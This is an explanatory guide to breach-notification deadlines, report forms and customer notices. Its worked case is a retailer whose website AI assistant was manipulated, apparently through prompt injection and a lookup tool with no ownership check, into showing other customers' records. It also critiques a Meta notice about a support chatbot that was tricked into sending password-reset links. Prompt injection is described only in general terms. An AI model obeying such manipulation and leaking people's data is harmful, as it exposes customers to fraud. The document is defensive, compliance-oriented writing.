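The range in the first report comes from the logs. By Friday the team has matched 1,200 people to replies the attacker received. The tools fetched 4,600 rows in all.

The retailer should notify the Californians before the legal deadline of November 5. A Californian whose security answer a stranger now has needs the warning as urgently as a customer in Dublin, so the retailer should write to both on the same day. Earlier notice also brings forward the deadline for the attorney general's copy, which is due within 15 days of notifying the Californians. If they hear on October 20, the copy is due by November 4. For the other 500 Americans, the retailer has to check each state's list and deadline. New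 York's 30 days also end on November 5.

The Friday 14:00 deadline is slightly early because the hour in which the retailer became aware doesn't count. In both the UK and the EU, the 72 hours strictly end at 15:00, but nobody should plan to use the extra hour.

The Council of the EU's October negotiating position proposes 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). If that became law, the retailer could not wait until Monday. The EU's 1971 regulation on time limits moves a weekend deadline to the next working day only if the period is "expressed otherwise than in hours", as quoted in a 1970s EU court document published by Sdu. The rule that a period must include at least two working days would not extend the deadline either, since Wednesday, Thursday and Friday are all working days. The UK report would still be due on Friday.

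California's 30 days are calendar days, as Data Protection Report notes, so weekends count. October 7 is day 1 and November 5 is day 30. The date of "discovery" is less certain. If a customer had sent a convincing screenshot on October 2, the attorney general could argue that the retailer discovered the breach then, and the safe deadline would be November 1. The same screenshot could also bring forward the European deadlines.

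### The first report and the follow-up

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) is a draft form for all EU authorities and gives a good idea of what they want to know. The EDPB took comments until August 5 and will decide when authorities start using it, according to the consultation page, *Template for personal data breach notification*. Until they do, the retailer uses the Irish authority's own form.

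The retailer would file Friday's report on the draft form as a new notification marked "incomplete". It would enter the time it became aware of the breach and, if more than 72 hours had passed, the reasons for the delay. The form lists over twenty kinds of incident, but none is the manipulation of an AI assistant. The nearest are "Data exfiltration / unauthorised extraction of personal data" and "Incorrect access permissions". The retailer should choose the one that fits the cause and describe the assistant's part in the free-text field.

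On October 9 the retailer should choose "To be determined" for the start date, because the team is still reading the logs. This option is available only in an incomplete report and commits the company to giving an answer later. "Cannot be determined" would mean that the company doesn't expect to find out.

The follow-up on October 19 gives the final count and a breakdown by country. On the form, companies also explain what they mean by a "record", since 500 records could be five facts about each of 100 people or 100 facts about each of five people. The retailer would report five types of data about 3,450 people, explain why it left out the 850 rows that did not appear in any reply, and attach a dated copy of its risk assessment.

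### What changes if the facts change

If the attacker got only the system prompt, and the prompt names nobody and contains no keys, there is no personal data breach. The retailer doesn't have to report to either authority or notify customers, though a contract may still require it to warn a supplier. Before concluding this, it should check that no tool call returned another person's record. If it has already reported the incident as a precaution, it can correct the report without penalty, and the EDPB's draft form has an option for withdrawing a report.

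Suppose instead that the records held names, email addresses and orders, but no security answers. The European reports would still be due on Friday, because a thief can use order details for fraud. Whether the retailer must tell the 2,350 European and British customers depends on what they bought. The risk to them is probably high if they bought medicines, but probably not if they bought garden tools. California law would no longer require the retailer to notify customers there or send a copy of the notice to the attorney general, but the retailer should still tell those customers. The proposed EU threshold could also remove the duty to report in the EU, leaving only the UK report compulsory.

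When a supplier finds the breach, the main change is when each period starts. Suppose the chatbot vendor confirms the theft on Sunday, October 4, and tells the retailer on Tuesday at 14:00. The Friday deadline does not change, because the retailer in principle becomes aware when the vendor informs it. California's period also runs from the vendor's message, so the date there is still November 5. In New York the cautious date moves to November 3, which is 30 days after the vendor's discovery. If the vendor's email arrived at 10:00 on Sunday and nobody opened it until Tuesday, the authority could well count from Sunday, and the report would be due on Wednesday. The draft form has a field for the date of the vendor's warning, so the authority will see any gap. The EDPB also suggests naming the vendor in the report if the vendor caused a breach that affects many of its other clients.

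Missing logs change how many people may be affected, but not the deadlines. If two weeks of logs are gone, 3,450 becomes a minimum. Suppose the faulty tool could reach 90,000 customers during those weeks. If the attack was running both before and after the gap, it was almost certainly running during it, so the retailer should write to all 90,000. Cancelling everyone's security answers removes part of the danger, but doesn't protect customers who use the same answers on other websites. In its final report, the retailer would give the number of people as "cannot be determined" and explain why. It would need one notice for people whose data the attacker saw and another for people whose data the attacker may have seen.

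### Writing the notice

One text can serve all three places if it uses California's title and headings and adds what the GDPR requires, mainly the likely consequences and a contact. For the retailer it might read:

> **Notice of Data Breach**
>
> **What Happened?** Between September 8 and October 6, 2026, someone manipulated the AI assistant on our website into showing them other customers' records, including yours. Our software failed to block those requests.
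>
> **What Information Was Involved?** They saw your name, your email address, your recent orders, and your security question and answer. They did not see your password or card number, because the assistant had no access to them.
>
> **What We Are Doing.** On October 6 we cut off the assistant's access to customer records. We also cancelled your security answer, so nobody can use it to open your account with us. We have reported the breach to the data-protection authorities.
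>
> **What You Can Do.** If you use the same security answer on another website, we recommend changing it there today. Someone who knows what you ordered may contact you about a refund or a delivery and ask for a card number or a code. We will never ask for either. If this happens, we recommend ending the call and contacting us through our website.
>
> **For More Information.** Our data protection officer can answer your questions at the phone number and address below.

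The first sentence of the notice names the assistant because customers may have used it and will want to know whether to trust it again. "Manipulated" is accurate only if the attacker steered the model. If the attacker just typed in other people's order numbers, the notice should say that the assistant showed records without checking who was asking. The notice avoids "prompt injection" because most readers wouldn't know the term, and "a sophisticated attack" because it would mostly excuse the company.

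The retailer can write "they saw" because its logs contain the replies. The version for people in the unlogged weeks should say "may have seen". Companies often write "may have" to everyone, so people who were certainly affected think they probably weren't.

The retailer should send the notice separately, not in a newsletter, and in the customer's language. Leaving out links is safer because criminals will copy the notice. The retailer has to keep the notice consistent with its reports. The EDPB's draft form includes a request for the text sent to customers, so an authority can easily compare the notice with the reports.

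### Meta's notice to Instagram users

Meta's notice of June 12, 2026, about the stolen Instagram accounts, gives the cause as "a bug in our account recovery system" that may have let someone reset the reader's password. The notice does several things well. It gives the dates of the breach and lists what a stranger could have found in the account. It tells readers how to find out whether their connected Facebook or Threads accounts were affected, which saves many of them needless worry. It also gives specific advice and an address for questions.

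Meta's notice to the people who had lost their accounts never mentions AI. A week earlier, Meta had told Nebraska's attorney general about the "AI-assisted" support tool and the failed email check, in a letter about 37 users in the state.

Meta can reasonably reply that the bug was in ordinary code and that the AI tool worked as intended. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, describes the attackers as "tricking" the chatbot, but its summary is AI-generated and is weak evidence against Meta's account. If the attackers didn't need to manipulate the assistant, Meta would have been wrong to write that they had. It could still have written that its AI support assistant sent a password reset link for the reader's account to someone else's email address. That sentence is about as short as the one Meta used, and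 readers could have understood what had happened.

The missing explanation also weakens the advice. The notice recommends two-factor authentication without mentioning that the attackers could not log in to accounts that had it, which is the best reason to turn it on. It doesn't suggest warning friends, although an attacker could have written to them in the owner's name. It also contains links, even though it warns readers about links in suspicious emails.

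The notice is adequate for securing an account but much less useful for deciding whether to rely on the support assistant again.

### How much of the method to reveal

Customers need to know that the assistant disclosed their data, but they don't need instructions for repeating the attack. Before the repair, the retailer should leave out any detail that would help someone attack the assistant in its current state. It should also leave out details that would help someone attack other companies' assistants, because its vendor may have sold the same faulty lookup tool to 50 other shops.

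| Detail | Notice to customers | Report to the authority | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant showed other people's records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The software failed to check who owned an order | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Which channels still have the fault | No | Yes | No longer applies |
| Tool names and parameters | No | If the authority asks | Rarely useful |
| The attacker's messages | No | If the authority asks | By type, without the wording |

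The retailer should assume that anyone can read the customer notice, since California's attorney general publishes the sample notices that companies file. Reports to authorities can become public too, as Meta's letter to Nebraska did. The retailer should put sensitive technical details in a separate attachment and ask the authority to keep it confidential.

An unrepaired flaw is seldom a good reason to delay the notice itself. The retailer's engineers cut off access to the customer data on the first day, so a general description of the flaw gives an attacker nothing to use. If the data is still exposed, a company should switch off the tool and then write to customers. Secrecy helps even less when the method is already circulating, as it was on Telegram before Meta acted.

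Once the vendor has fixed the tool for all its clients, the retailer can publish more, including which check was missing and what the attack looked like in the logs. Other companies could then search their own logs for the same pattern.
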